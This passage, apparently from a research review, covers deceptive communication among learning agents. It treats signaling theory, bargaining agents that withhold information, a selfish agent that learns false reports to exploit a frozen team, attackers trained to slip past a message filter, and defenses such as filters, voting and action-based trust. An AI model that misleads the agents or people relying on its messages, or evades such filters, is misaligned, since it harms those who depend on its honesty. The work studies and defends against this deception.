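Punishment, which cheap talk lacks, can also limit deception. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three classes of aggressiveness. At the start, 85% of the agents signaled falsely. Agents that lost a fight lost more resources if their signal had been false. Severe penalties eventually eliminated deception, but it persisted under somewhat milder ones.

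### When the sender earns its reward by misleading

When interests are completely opposed, messages are useless to the receiver at every equilibrium, but a population may not be at equilibrium. In 2012 Elliott Wagner analysed a signaling game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, in which payoffs were totally opposed and messages had no direct effect on payoffs. Under the replicator dynamics, play was chaotic and never converged. The messages carried some information about the state during play, though they would carry none at equilibrium.

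Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, give a simpler game in which the mechanism is easy to follow. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The sender gains b_s if the receiver ends up wrong and loses c_s if it ends up right. The receiver gains b_r for being right and loses c_r for being wrong. Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. Up to a common factor that sets the speed, the replicator equations are

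dx/dt = (b_s + c_s) · x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −(b_r + c_r) · y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe reports, and belief declines when more than half of senders lie. Once most receivers assume the opposite of what they hear, honest senders do better than liars, so honesty spreads and trust then returns. The shares of liars and believers circle around the point where both are one half and never reach it.

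Reports carry information during these cycles. If stakes are equal and the populations start with 90% liars and 50% believers, the share of liars swings between 90% and 10%. At either extreme a report carries 0.53 bits, since a report that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. The information drops to zero each time the share of liars passes one half. Because the cycles are closed, both shares average one half over a full cycle, and both roles earn on average exactly what they would if receivers guessed.

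In a finite population the cycles eventually end. Vieira and Fontanari also simulated players that copy more successful players in the same role, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Chance pushes the populations off the cycle until one role loses a strategy, which copying can't bring back. The other role then adapts and wins from then on. In one run the believers died out, the senders all became truthful, and the receivers kept disbelieving true reports. In large populations the winner is almost always the role with less at stake, where the stakes are b_s + c_s for senders and b_r + c_r for receivers. Players with more at stake copy each other faster, so their role tends to lose a strategy first.

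This last result probably doesn't carry over directly to networks that are still training, because they can keep trying an action that has nearly disappeared from their policy. But a receiver whose training has stopped is in the same position as the population that lost a strategy.

### Five predictions

1. More conflict means less information. If the state is continuous and the agents find the most informative equilibrium, the number of bits should fall smoothly as the bias rises, even where the number of intervals stays the same. With only a few possible states, it may not fall at first. Agents that do worse than this may simply be at a less informative equilibrium.

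2. Beyond some level of conflict, no information passes at equilibrium. For uniform states and squared losses this happens at a bias of 0.25. Where interests are totally opposed, messages should be worth nothing to the receiver. The exceptions to check for are repeated encounters and a second subject on which the sender has no reason to lie.

3. Some deception can persist if enough messages stay honest. The limit is the rate of misleading messages at which the receiver would do better by ignoring them, and at equilibrium the receiver should earn at least as much as it would without a channel.

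4. Play may cycle without settling while information still passes. A measurement taken at one moment in training could then show informative messages, or a receiver that is losing badly, in a game where neither would be true on average. Rewards need to be averaged over a long stretch of training.

5. Receivers that adapt discount or ignore misleading messages. A sender that keeps its receiver below the no-channel reward for long should therefore need a receiver that has stopped learning, learns too slowly, or can't tell when the sender's messages have changed their use.

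## Do agents with partly opposed rewards learn to communicate?

The first experiments that gave neural networks a message channel and separate rewards found almost no communication. A later experiment found that agents can communicate under a mild conflict of interest. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the games used.

### Bargaining with and without cheap talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained two agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool holds up to five of each, and each agent has a private value from 0 to 10 for one unit of each item. The agents take turns proposing what to keep for themselves, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal and taking what is left. Neither earns anything if they run out of turns or if one accepts a proposal for more items than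 the pool holds.

The researchers could open or close two channels. The first let each agent see the other's latest proposal, which was binding because it determined the payoff. The second carried strings of up to six symbols from a set of eleven. These symbols had no meaning at the start and weren't binding. When only this cheap-talk channel was open, proposals still determined the payoff, but agents had to accept or refuse them without seeing them. In principle, an agent could send symbols that its partner had come to associate with generous offers and then keep everything.

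In one condition, each agent earned the value of its own share. In the other, each earned the combined value of both shares, and Cao and colleagues call these agents prosocial. Both conditions used the same networks and learning rule (REINFORCE, with each agent updating only its own policy).

Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals did learn to bargain. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, more strawberries than there were. B asked for four peppers and two cherries. A dropped its claim to strawberries, B asked for one cherry fewer, and A accepted. A's share was worth 37 of the 76 points it would have got from the whole pool, and B's 35 of its 57. Together they earned 72 out of a possible 77. If A had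 taken everything, the total would have been 76, so a high joint reward doesn't mean the agents struck a fair deal.

The table gives the joint reward as a share of the best possible, for the middle half of test games.

| Agents | Proposals visible | Cheap talk only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.81–0.95 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Prosocial | 0.89–1.0 | 1.0–1.0 | 0.88–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |

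Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents, which averaged 0.75 with it and 0.77 with no channel. Prosocial agents averaged 0.99 with cheap talk and 0.95 without a channel. They could do well without one because a simple habit, such as one agent taking everything it values at all, already captures most of the joint reward.

Cao and colleagues also trained separate networks to guess the agents' private values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, these networks guessed B's values correctly 81% of the time and A's 26%, compared with 20% by chance. B had become the sender and A the receiver, although the game did not assign these roles. For selfish pairs, the networks were correct 25% of the time for B and 21% for A. Most of the selfish agents' messages were one symbol repeated, whatever the pool contained. These agents claimed every item on every turn, and which one ended up with the pool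 varied at random.

This outcome makes some sense once both agents claim everything. An agent that accepts such a proposal gets nothing, and so does an agent that holds out until the game ends. Training therefore favours neither choice, and a message can't help the receiver choose. The agents also couldn't lie, because they had no shared code to exploit. The sender in the earlier two-state game could mislead its receiver only because the two had first learned an honest code under shared rewards. Agents that start with conflicting rewards may never develop such a code.

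### Was it the conflict or the learning?

Cao and colleagues explain the failure partly by citing Crawford and Sobel, who they say predict no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That reading is too strong, because in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, coarse communication remains possible until the divergence, measured by a single bias parameter, reaches a threshold. The negotiation game has no such parameter, so it's hard to tell whether it lies beyond a comparable threshold.

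They also conjecture that cheap talk was less trustworthy because the agents had no memory of earlier games. A partner that promised one thing and proposed another faced no later punishment, and repeated play might change that.

The training settings could also have mattered. Each agent earned a bonus for varying its choices, to encourage exploration, with a weight of 0.05 for proposals and for the decision to end the game but only 0.001 for symbols. A sender with so little reason to explore may settle on a single symbol early. Prosocial agents learned to communicate with the same weights, which is good evidence that the prosocial reward made the difference. But weak exploration could still do more harm where communicating brings less benefit.

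One comparison in the paper's appendix seems to show selfish agents communicating, but the result probably reflects agents that failed to learn without a channel. When every game could run for the full ten turns, selfish agents averaged 0.74 with cheap talk and 0.23 with no channel. The usual test for communication compares rewards with and without a channel, and by that measure these agents appear to communicate. But the cheap-talk score had hardly changed from 0.75, while the score without a channel had fallen from 0.77.

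Lazaridou and Baroni group this result with a similar one from agents in a more complex environment. They also note that discrete messages are hard to learn even for cooperative agents. We therefore need a comparison like the one with prosocial agents before we can attribute a failure to communicate to conflicting rewards.

### Paying senders for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed five agents in two games where each agent earns a point for every apple it picks from a shared supply. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others,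 but all earn more if everybody cooperates.

At every step each agent also sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. When the agents' only reward for learning what to send was the apples they collected themselves, there was almost no sign that one agent's symbol affected what another did next. These games are difficult for standard learning algorithms even without a message channel, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of conflict on communication than the negotiation game result.

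Jaques and colleagues then added a reward for influence. For a message m from one agent, the extra reward was

c = Σⱼ D_KL [ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives agent j's likely actions after message m, given what it sees, sⱼ. The second gives its likely actions averaged over the messages the sender could have sent. D_KL measures how far apart the two are. If a listener would turn left half the time on average, but does so 90% of the time after m, the sender earns about 0.53 bits. If m doesn't affect the listener, the sender earns nothing.

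Agents with this reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training in both games. Their messages also became more informative about their own actions. But influence was rare, exceeding a sender's own average in less than 10% of steps, and symbols were strongly correlated with other agents' next actions only in those steps.

A speaker gets the extra reward for changing the listener's behaviour, whether or not the change helps the listener. Jaques and colleagues argue that this should still lead to useful messages. A listener learns to act only from the reward for its own apples and can ignore the channel, so it will respond to a message only if doing so helps it. To support this, they sampled 100 training settings and found that agents more open to influence tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*.

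I would not rely heavily on that correlation. Some settings train agents better than others, and agents there may both earn more and respond more to messages without one causing the other. The argument itself holds only on average, and only for a listener that keeps learning. A listener that gains from most of a sender's messages will keep responding to the few that mislead it, like the receiver whose sender misled it in 40% of the cases where their interests conflicted. Jaques and colleagues recognise part of this, noting that their agents met repeatedly, so a lying sender would lose influence over time, and that this might not hold in one-shot encounters.

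The design also removes much of the conflict it is supposed to overcome. In the best setting for *Cleanup*, the reward for the sender's messages put no weight on its own apples, so the sender learned only to influence others through them. This is a good way to get agents to communicate, but it can't show how selfish senders would use a working channel.

### A conflict measured in degrees

Noukhovitch and colleagues left the sender's reward unchanged and varied the degree of conflict between the agents. In their game, each agent has a target point on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further round than the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. If the messages are uninformative, both agents lose 90° on average.

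The bias b is the angle between the sender's and receiver's targets, and it determines how much their interests conflict. The targets coincide at 0° and lie on opposite sides of the circle at 180°, where every degree that one agent gains the other loses. In between, the agents disagree about the exact point but can both do better than guessing. The table gives the losses when the receiver learns the sender's target exactly and then picks either its own target or the point halfway between the two.

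| Bias b | Receiver picks its own target: sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Receiver picks halfway: each agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 60° | 60° | 0° | 30° |
| 120° | 120° | 0° | 60° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 90° |

An answer halfway between their targets is better than guessing for both agents at every bias below 180°. But the receiver may not give that answer, because it always prefers its own target.

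Both agents were small neural networks. The sender chose one symbol from a fixed set and learned from its own loss through REINFORCE. The receiver answered with a number, so it could learn directly from the gradient of its own error. Neither agent had a reward for influence or for being informative. The researchers tested seven biases from 0° to 180°. They tuned the training settings using the sum of the squared losses, so the results show what ordinary learning can achieve, which may be better than the result of a typical run.

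The agents learned to communicate. They shared the most information at a bias of 0°, less as the bias rose, and a negligible amount by 120°. This contradicts the idea, drawn from the two earlier studies, that selfish agents don't learn to use cheap talk. It also broadly agrees with signaling theory, which predicts that agents share less information when their interests conflict more. But the match may be looser than it seems, because the circle differs in an important way from the line that Crawford and Sobel studied.

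### Can a code on a circle be stable?

A calculation from the rules of the game suggests that no equilibrium existed for these codes. Suppose there are two or more messages, and the receiver always answers a given message with the same point on the circle, a different point for each message. Call the points a₁, a₂, and so on, in order around the circle, and let dᵢ be the gap between aᵢ and the next point.

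The sender always wants the answer nearest its own target. It therefore sends message i for every target between the halfway mark to the previous point and the halfway mark to the next. The middle of that arc is at aᵢ + (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁)/4. The receiver, knowing this, would do best to answer with the middle of the arc plus b. At equilibrium that has to be the answer it already gives:

aᵢ = aᵢ + (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁)/4 + b, which gives dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ − 4b

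So each gap must be 4b shorter than the one before. A similar rule holds on the line, where each interval is 4b longer than the last, going from one end to the other. On a circle, the sequence of gaps returns to the first one, so with N messages the first gap would have to be 4bN shorter than itself, which is possible only if b is 0.

At any other bias, one of the agents can always do better by changing its side of the code. The argument doesn't cover receivers that answer a message at random among several points, and I haven't ruled out informative equilibria of that kind. Some codes are also stable because the information they carry is useless to the receiver. For example, a message could reveal that the target is at either 20° or 200°, with equal probability. The receiver would lose 90° on average wherever it pointed, so it would gain nothing by using the message, and the sender would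 have no reason to stop sending it.

Learning might instead keep moving the code round the circle. Suppose the bias is 60° and each of four symbols covers a quarter of the circle. A receiver that has adapted to this code answers each symbol with the middle of its quarter plus 60°, so the receiver's average error is 22.5° and the sender's is 60°. The sender then does better by using each symbol for the quarter centred on the receiver's answer to it, which swaps the two errors. The receiver adapts again, and the code moves another 60°. After six rounds, every symbol is back where it started.

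Neither agent ever wins this chase, but over a full round each loses about 41° on average, less than half of what it would lose without a channel. The sender's symbol always narrows its target to a quarter of the circle, so the messages carry two bits throughout, even though the meaning of each symbol keeps changing. The chase can continue indefinitely because a circle has no end, whereas a sender that kept exaggerating on a line would reach the end of the scale.

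Neural networks learn in small steps, so a real code would drift instead of jumping, and the faster learner would probably have the advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues remark that their runs never settled, as this calculation would lead one to expect. The information they measured at biases above 0° therefore probably reflects what passed between the agents while they were still adapting to each other, rather than how much they could share at an equilibrium.

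Seen this way, the sender does mislead the receiver, but only briefly. Just after the sender moves its code by 60°, the receiver still interprets each symbol the old way. Two-thirds of the time, the sender's target lies outside the quarter that the receiver associates with the symbol. The receiver's answer is also better for the sender and worse for the receiver than an up-to-date answer would be. By the definition that uses the receiver's learned code as the reference, those messages are deceptive until the receiver catches up.

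The calculation doesn't explain why the messages no longer carried information at a bias of 120°. In the four-symbol example, each agent's loss would average about 71° at that bias, still better than the 90° expected with no channel. One possible reason is that the agent that has fallen behind loses 120° at that point in the cycle. It gains in the short run by sending less informative messages, and learning that follows current rewards could push it to do so, even though both agents would do better over the whole cycle if they kept communicating.

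### When the receiver is the exploiter

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried messages made of real numbers instead of discrete symbols. The receiver then learned to read the sender's target from the message and used it for its own benefit, against the sender's interest. If the receiver reads the target perfectly, it loses nothing and the sender loses b. When b is above 90°, the sender ends up worse off than if it had sent nothing.

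Here the receiver manipulates the sender. The sender's messages are accurate and do not mislead the receiver, but they reveal too much.

Why the sender reveals the target is less clear, since it could hide the target by sending the same number every time. One likely reason is that a real number that varies smoothly with the target can reveal it almost exactly, so the sender would have to learn to be vague. A sender with only a few symbols is vague from the start because it has to use each one for many targets.

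### An agent that had reason to hide

Noukhovitch and colleagues also revisited the negotiation game. They found that one of the two agents had an advantage and learned to hide its proposals from the other. When they changed the rule that ends the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate. They conclude that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it.

The ending rule matters because the last offer before time runs out is hard to refuse. Cao and colleagues had already found that, with a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent that moved first could wait until the ninth turn and make a lopsided offer, which its partner had to accept or get nothing. With both channels open and all ten turns available, selfish agents averaged 10.0 turns per game. When the researchers drew the limit at random between four and ten, the average fell to 3.4. They had introduced the random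 limit to remove the first mover's advantage, but the later experiment suggests that it didn't remove all of it.

An agent in the stronger position gains little from letting its partner see what it is asking for. If the partner can see a greedy proposal, it can refuse and hold out for a better one. If it can't, refusing is risky, because the next hidden proposal may be just as greedy, or the game may end before it is made.

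Another experiment by Cao and colleagues points the same way, although in this one the researchers controlled what was hidden. They trained one selfish agent with ten others, some of them prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial ones. When its partners could see its proposals but had no cheap talk, and it couldn't identify them, it got between 76% and 88% of the value it placed on the whole pool. When they could only receive cheap talk, it got between 97% and 100%. A prosocial partner is rewarded only for the total, so it has little reason to stop the selfish agent from taking everything. When the selfish agent could identify its partners, it got at least 95% even with its proposals visible, which suggests that it had learned whom it could exploit.

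Withholding information in this way isn't deceptive, because a symbol that never varies doesn't make any false state seem more likely. It is also easier to learn than lying, which requires a receiver that already relies on some code. To withhold information, a sender only has to stop doing whatever reveals its position, and training will push it to do so whenever the receiver uses that information against it.

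A sender that has learned to withhold information can look just like one that never learned to communicate, since both may repeat a single symbol whatever they see. Changing the ending rule can distinguish the two. If selfish agents start to communicate once the rule no longer gives one of them a reason to hide, their earlier silence can't have come only from an inability to learn a code. The same check would be worth running on the apple games, where either explanation could still account for the selfish agents' silence.

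## How did one selfish agent learn to mislead a team?

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave a selfish agent a communication code to exploit, which the selfish agents in the negotiation game had lacked. They trained a team of cooperative agents to share what they saw, froze the team's policy, and replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward. The new agent learned to send false reports, and in each of three tasks it earned more than twice as much reward as when it couldn't send messages. When the team resumed training, the new agent's advantage disappeared.

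### A team that shares its observations

The agents move around a grid. Each one sees nearby obstacles and some private information, such as which cells it has visited, but not which cells the others have visited. During training, a small network called the encoder learns to compress this view into a list of numbers, which the agent sends to every agent within range.

The agents combine these messages with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between them:

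X′ = Σₖ Sᵏ X Hₖ

Each row of X is one agent's message. S is a table with a 1 wherever two agents are in range, rescaled to keep the numbers stable, so SᵏX collects information that has travelled over k links. Hₖ holds the learned weights for information from that distance. Another network then turns each agent's row of X′ into probabilities for moving in one of four directions or waiting. Every step is differentiable, as in DIAL, so gradients from one agent's action can train another agent's encoder.

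Each agent earns its own reward, but cooperative training makes an action more likely if it helped anyone on the team. All the agents share one set of weights, which training adjusts to increase their total reward. At this stage, no agent has a reason to mislead the others.

### Training through frozen teammates

The selfish agent gets its own encoder and its own weights, θₙ, and only these change. It learns from the gradient

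g = E[ Σⱼ ∇_θₙ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ ]

The sum runs over every agent j, including the selfish agent n. The probability that agent j takes action aⱼ is πⱼ(aⱼ | z), where z is what all the agents observe. The selfish agent's advantage, Aₙ, is how much better it did than a separate network predicted. That network sees the whole grid but is only needed in training.

The term for j = n is an ordinary policy gradient. The other terms concern the actions of the selfish agent's teammates. Their weights are frozen, but their action probabilities still depend on the selfish agent's messages, which depend on θₙ. So if a teammate's action benefits the selfish agent, the update changes the selfish agent's messages to make that action more likely.

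Suppose the message is a single number x, and a teammate turns left with probability σ(2x), where σ is the logistic function. At x = 0, it turns left half the time. Suppose the selfish agent's advantage is +1 when the teammate turns left and −1 when it turns right. The gradient with respect to x is 1 in both cases, since 2 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 1 after a left turn and (−2 × 0.5) × (−1) = 1 after a right turn. With a step size of 0.1, x rises to 0.1, and the teammate turns left 55% of the time.

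The 2 in this calculation is the teammate's own weight. An independent learner wouldn't know this weight and could learn only from its reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that the gradient used here is instead the one that would train a single controller of the whole team to maximise the selfish agent's reward, except that only the selfish agent's weights can change.

### Gains and losses in three tasks

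In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which are obstacles. An agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the map. The agents start on the left and earn rewards only for cells on the right. In path planning, 16 agents move around a small warehouse, and each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, so they have to avoid each other without seeing each other.

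The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 test episodes. In the "silent" column, the selfish agent couldn't send messages to the others.

| Task | Cooperative team only | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sending | After the team re-adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | team 67.1 | selfish 45.5, team 58.6 | selfish 103.7, team 45.6 | selfish 32.9, team 60.8 |
| Split coverage | team 52.9 | selfish 27.6, team 47.5 | selfish 90.9, team 34.8 | selfish 10.4, team 50.8 |
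| Path planning | team 29.1 | selfish 17.8, team 28.0 | selfish 37.7, team 8.9 | selfish 5.6, team 27.1 |

The selfish agent earned 128% more reward in coverage, 229% more in split coverage and 112% more in path planning when it could send messages. Its teammates' reward fell by 22%, 27% and 68%, respectively. The path-planning gain is the least certain, because the selfish agent's reward without messages varied widely between episodes (mean 17.8, standard deviation 19.8).

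These percentages may overstate how much the messages helped. The paper's test plots suggest that the silent agent was the same trained agent with its messages switched off. If so, it had learned to move while misleading its teammates, and it might have done better if it had trained without being able to send messages.

The first column also isn't directly comparable with the others. Six agents averaging 67.1 cells would have covered 403, but the coverage map has only about 346 free cells. The total fits the map if the average is for five agents. The silent column is a safer baseline for measuring the team's loss, so it is the better one to compare against.

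The selfish agent's messages left the group's total reward about the same in split coverage but reduced it in path planning. In split coverage, the selfish agent and its five teammates together earned about 265 whether it was silent or sending messages, and the same after re-adaptation. The messages changed who got the cells but not how many the team covered. In path planning, the group's total fell from 438 to 171. The selfish agent gained about 20 points and its 15 teammates lost about 287, or 14 points for each one it gained. The teammates also did much worse than a cooperative team with no channel, which averaged 22.4. This is manipulation in the strict sense, although the team with no channel also had no selfish member.

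### What the false reports contained

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter to find out what the selfish agent was sending. Each of its 50,000 training samples paired a message from a cooperative agent with the view that produced it. The interpreter could turn any message into a map of visited cells or, in path planning, a goal location.

The interpreter decoded cooperative agents' messages into roughly correct maps. It decoded the selfish agent's messages into cells that agent hadn't covered or a goal that wasn't its own, and its accuracy score was significantly lower for these messages in all three tasks. A second interpreter used the output of the graph neural network to reconstruct each agent's estimate of the area the whole team had covered. These estimates were also wrong when the selfish agent was sending messages, so its messages had changed the information its teammates acted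 on.

"False" here means false in the team's code, the only code the interpreter learned and the one the frozen teammates still respond to. The selfish agent could be using its own code consistently, and an interpreter trained on its messages might recover its true position and coverage.

In the coverage tasks, an obvious lie is to report unvisited cells as visited, so that teammates go elsewhere and leave those cells to the sender. The results fit the selfish agent telling this lie, but it could also have gained just by confusing its competitors. Replacing its messages with random ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

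In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) used Blumenkamp and Prorok's code to make the selfish agent send correct messages while it kept competing for cells. The team then did about as well as when the selfish agent sent nothing. Most of the team's loss therefore came from the false messages, since a selfish competitor was present either way. Together with the interpreter results, this is good evidence that the messages were deceptive.

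### When lying doesn't pay

In another experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok blocked all movement between the two halves of the split map but let messages through. They put the selfish agent alone in the left half and the team in the right, so the two sides no longer competed for cells. The selfish agent learned to cover its half, and the team kept covering the other half as well as before. Switching the selfish agent's messages on or off made no difference to anyone's reward. When the selfish agent shared the right half with the team, the messages again made a significant difference.

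The gradient explains this result. In the example with the single number x, suppose the selfish agent's advantage is +1 whichever way its teammate turns. The gradient is then +1 after a left turn and −1 after a right turn. At x = 0 the two turns are equally likely, so the gradient averages to zero. More generally, the terms for teammates' actions average to zero whenever those actions don't affect the selfish agent's advantage. The gradient then doesn't push the agent towards misleading messages, though its messages might still drift away from the team's code by accident.

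### Did the deception emerge?

Blumenkamp and Prorok say that their agents learned adversarial communication without explicitly optimising for it, and that the selfish agent is "simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards." This is right in one sense, because the reward has no term for messages, truth or the team, and the same algorithm produced no harmful messages when the agents had nothing to compete for.

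But the setup made deception unusually easy to learn. The team had trained only with honest senders, so it had never had a reason to doubt a message. Its policy then stayed fixed while the selfish agent trained for at least twice as many steps as the team had, which was 40 million in the coverage task. The selfish agent also trained on gradients that showed how each change to its messages would alter its teammates' actions, so it optimised the messages for that influence. Because the agents were competing, misleading the others earned it the most reward.

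The selfish agent's success in misleading the team depended largely on the receivers being frozen. Once the team resumed training, its reward returned to nearly the level of the all-cooperative team, as signaling theory predicts for receivers that adapt. The selfish agent then earned less than it had when silent. It may have kept acting as if its teammates believed it, or the team may have learned to use its messages against it.

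This phase reversed the roles. The team adapted while the selfish agent's policy stayed fixed, according to Piazza and Behzadan, who reran the training. The team's recovery shows that receivers can learn to cope with one deceptive agent whose policy doesn't change. It doesn't show what happens when both sides keep learning, which Blumenkamp and Prorok leave to future work.

It is less clear whether the selfish agent needed the gradient through its teammates. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that had no access to the other agents' weights, and it still learned messages that seriously damaged a team. Learning from reward can therefore be enough. But that attacker's reward was the team's reward with the sign reversed, so any damage counted as success. An independent learner rewarded only for its own gain would have a harder problem, because it must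 find the particular false messages that benefit it. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that such a learner could succeed against frozen receivers, but neither tests this.

### Harm as a goal and harm as a side effect

Most research on defending teams against misleading messages uses attackers that gain when the team loses, like the one Xue and colleagues trained. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent instead has a reward that doesn't depend on how well the team does.

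First, the selfish agent has a reason to mislead only where its teammates' actions affect its own reward, so it had none on the fully divided map. An attacker rewarded for the team's losses would still have had a reason there, because the team in the other half still received its messages.

The attacker can also succeed by making communication useless. If the team stops listening, it loses the benefit of the channel, which is a gain for the attacker. A selfish agent, however, can't influence a team that no longer believes it, so in the long run it would do better to lie rarely enough that the team keeps listening. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent didn't need to limit its lies, because its receivers couldn't stop trusting it.

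Indifference can be just as serious a problem. In path planning, the selfish agent's teammates lost 14 points for every point it gained. Its reward didn't favour less destructive ways of getting the same benefit.

### Training a filter

Re-adaptation is the simplest defence, but it means retraining the whole team for each new deceptive agent. Xue and colleagues instead trained a message filter without changing the team's policies. They first trained a cooperative team, then picked one agent at random and trained a separate network to alter its messages. The chosen agent kept acting by its original policy, and a small penalty discouraged large changes to its messages.

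They tested this on several existing methods for learning to communicate. In a game where three predators hunt prey on a grid, the altered messages did little damage at first, when they were close to random noise. After training, the messages cut the team's reward by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another.

The filter has a detector, which estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor, which replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. It is trained using the team's reward and labels that show which training messages the attacker had altered. In the predator game, the filter restored the team's reward to nearly its level before the attack. In a traffic game where cars must avoid colliding at a junction, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In a harder version, the attack cut the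 success rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and it was 93.2% with the filter, but the results varied too much between training runs to be sure of an improvement.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train again. The attacker learned to get past the filter, which was now a frozen receiver itself. In the predator game, the team's reward fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other.

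To address this, they trained a population of attackers and filters. In each round, a new attacker trains against the current mixture of filters and a new filter trains against the current mixture of attackers, and both join the pool. The resulting defence is a mixture of filters, so an attacker can't tailor its messages to just one. In the predator game and two StarCraft scenarios, this raised the team's expected reward by a modest 2% to 11% compared with training a single filter. The method still relies on labelled examples of malicious messages.

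### Checking messages against other evidence

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that doesn't need to recognise malicious messages. An agent learns to act on a small random subset of the messages it receives. When deployed, it works out an action for every possible subset of that size and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers.

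With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs, and each pair votes for an action. If two senders are hostile, 13 pairs include a hostile message and 15 are entirely honest. An action with more than 13 votes is safe, because at least one honest pair must have voted for it. If this holds at every step, the agent's reward is at least as high as the worst it would get from honest pairs alone, whatever the hostile messages contain.

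Sun and colleagues tested the method on attackers trained to minimise one agent's reward. With one or two hostile senders, the agent did about as well as with none. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than undefended agents. They also tried adversarial training, in which the agent and an attacker take turns training. This worked no better than having no defence, and under strong attacks both adversarially trained and undefended agents sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages.

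Voting works less well when only one agent has a piece of information, such as where the food is, because most subsets won't include its message. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, compared the method with others and found that, for this reason, it performed poorly when there was no attack. The same would probably happen in the coverage task, where each agent's record of visited cells is private.

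Yu and colleagues instead have each agent weigh messages against what it has seen itself. If a message says there is a target at a spot the agent has just searched, the agent can tell the message is wrong. The agent scores the possible actions from its own observations, then adds scores from each message, multiplied by an estimate of that message's reliability between 0 and 1. If the agent's own observations favour action 1 by one point and a false message favours action 2 by three, the agent chooses action 2 with a probability of 88% when the message has full weight, 33% when its weight is 0.1, and 27% when there is no message.

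They trained the reliability estimate on about 300,000 samples in which they had altered two-thirds of the messages, half of those at random and half to do as much damage as possible. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without any tampering. They then tested the agents on four other kinds of attack in three cooperative tasks, and this method performed best overall. Adversarial training did help, but it slightly reduced performance when there was no attack. They chose the attacks one message at a time, whereas Sun and colleagues trained attackers to reduce reward over a whole game, which may explain why the two groups disagree.

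Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker when a message carries information the receiver can't check. This is a serious limitation for a team with a selfish member, because information that nobody else has is the easiest to lie about. Xue and colleagues' reconstructor similarly can't restore facts that only the sender knew.

Two more recent approaches change how the team communicates. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that teams often depend on a few links. In one method they tested, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. They trained an adversary to cut the most important links, then retrained the team to manage without them. Against learned attacks, this made the method 48% to 82% more robust than the defences they compared it with. The training limits the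 damage any one sender can do, but it removes messages rather than forging them, so agents don't practise recognising false ones. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) proposes replacing learned messages with symbols that people can read, coded as very long vectors. People could then read a selfish agent's reports without training an interpreter, although the reports could still be false.

### Checking messages against actions

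Piazza and Behzadan judge a sender by its next move, which is evidence a liar can't easily avoid producing. In their version, agents send their observations in a readable form. The receiver works out what it would have done if it had seen what the sender reports, and compares this with the sender's actual move. If that move looks much worse than the receiver's own choice, the receiver trusts the sender less. For example, an honest teammate wouldn't report some cells as visited and then go to visit them. Trust starts at 100% and rises or falls during the episode.

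They compared checking actions with a filter that learns what honest messages normally look like and rejects unusual ones. When the team was frozen, both worked about equally well against the selfish agent. After the team re-adapted, the filter became ineffective because the honest agents' messages had changed and looked unusual. Checking actions worked as well as before.

The method led receivers to distrust honest agents more often than to trust the selfish one. It also requires agents to see each other's moves and either share a policy or have access to each other's policies, so that a receiver can judge what an honest sender would have done.

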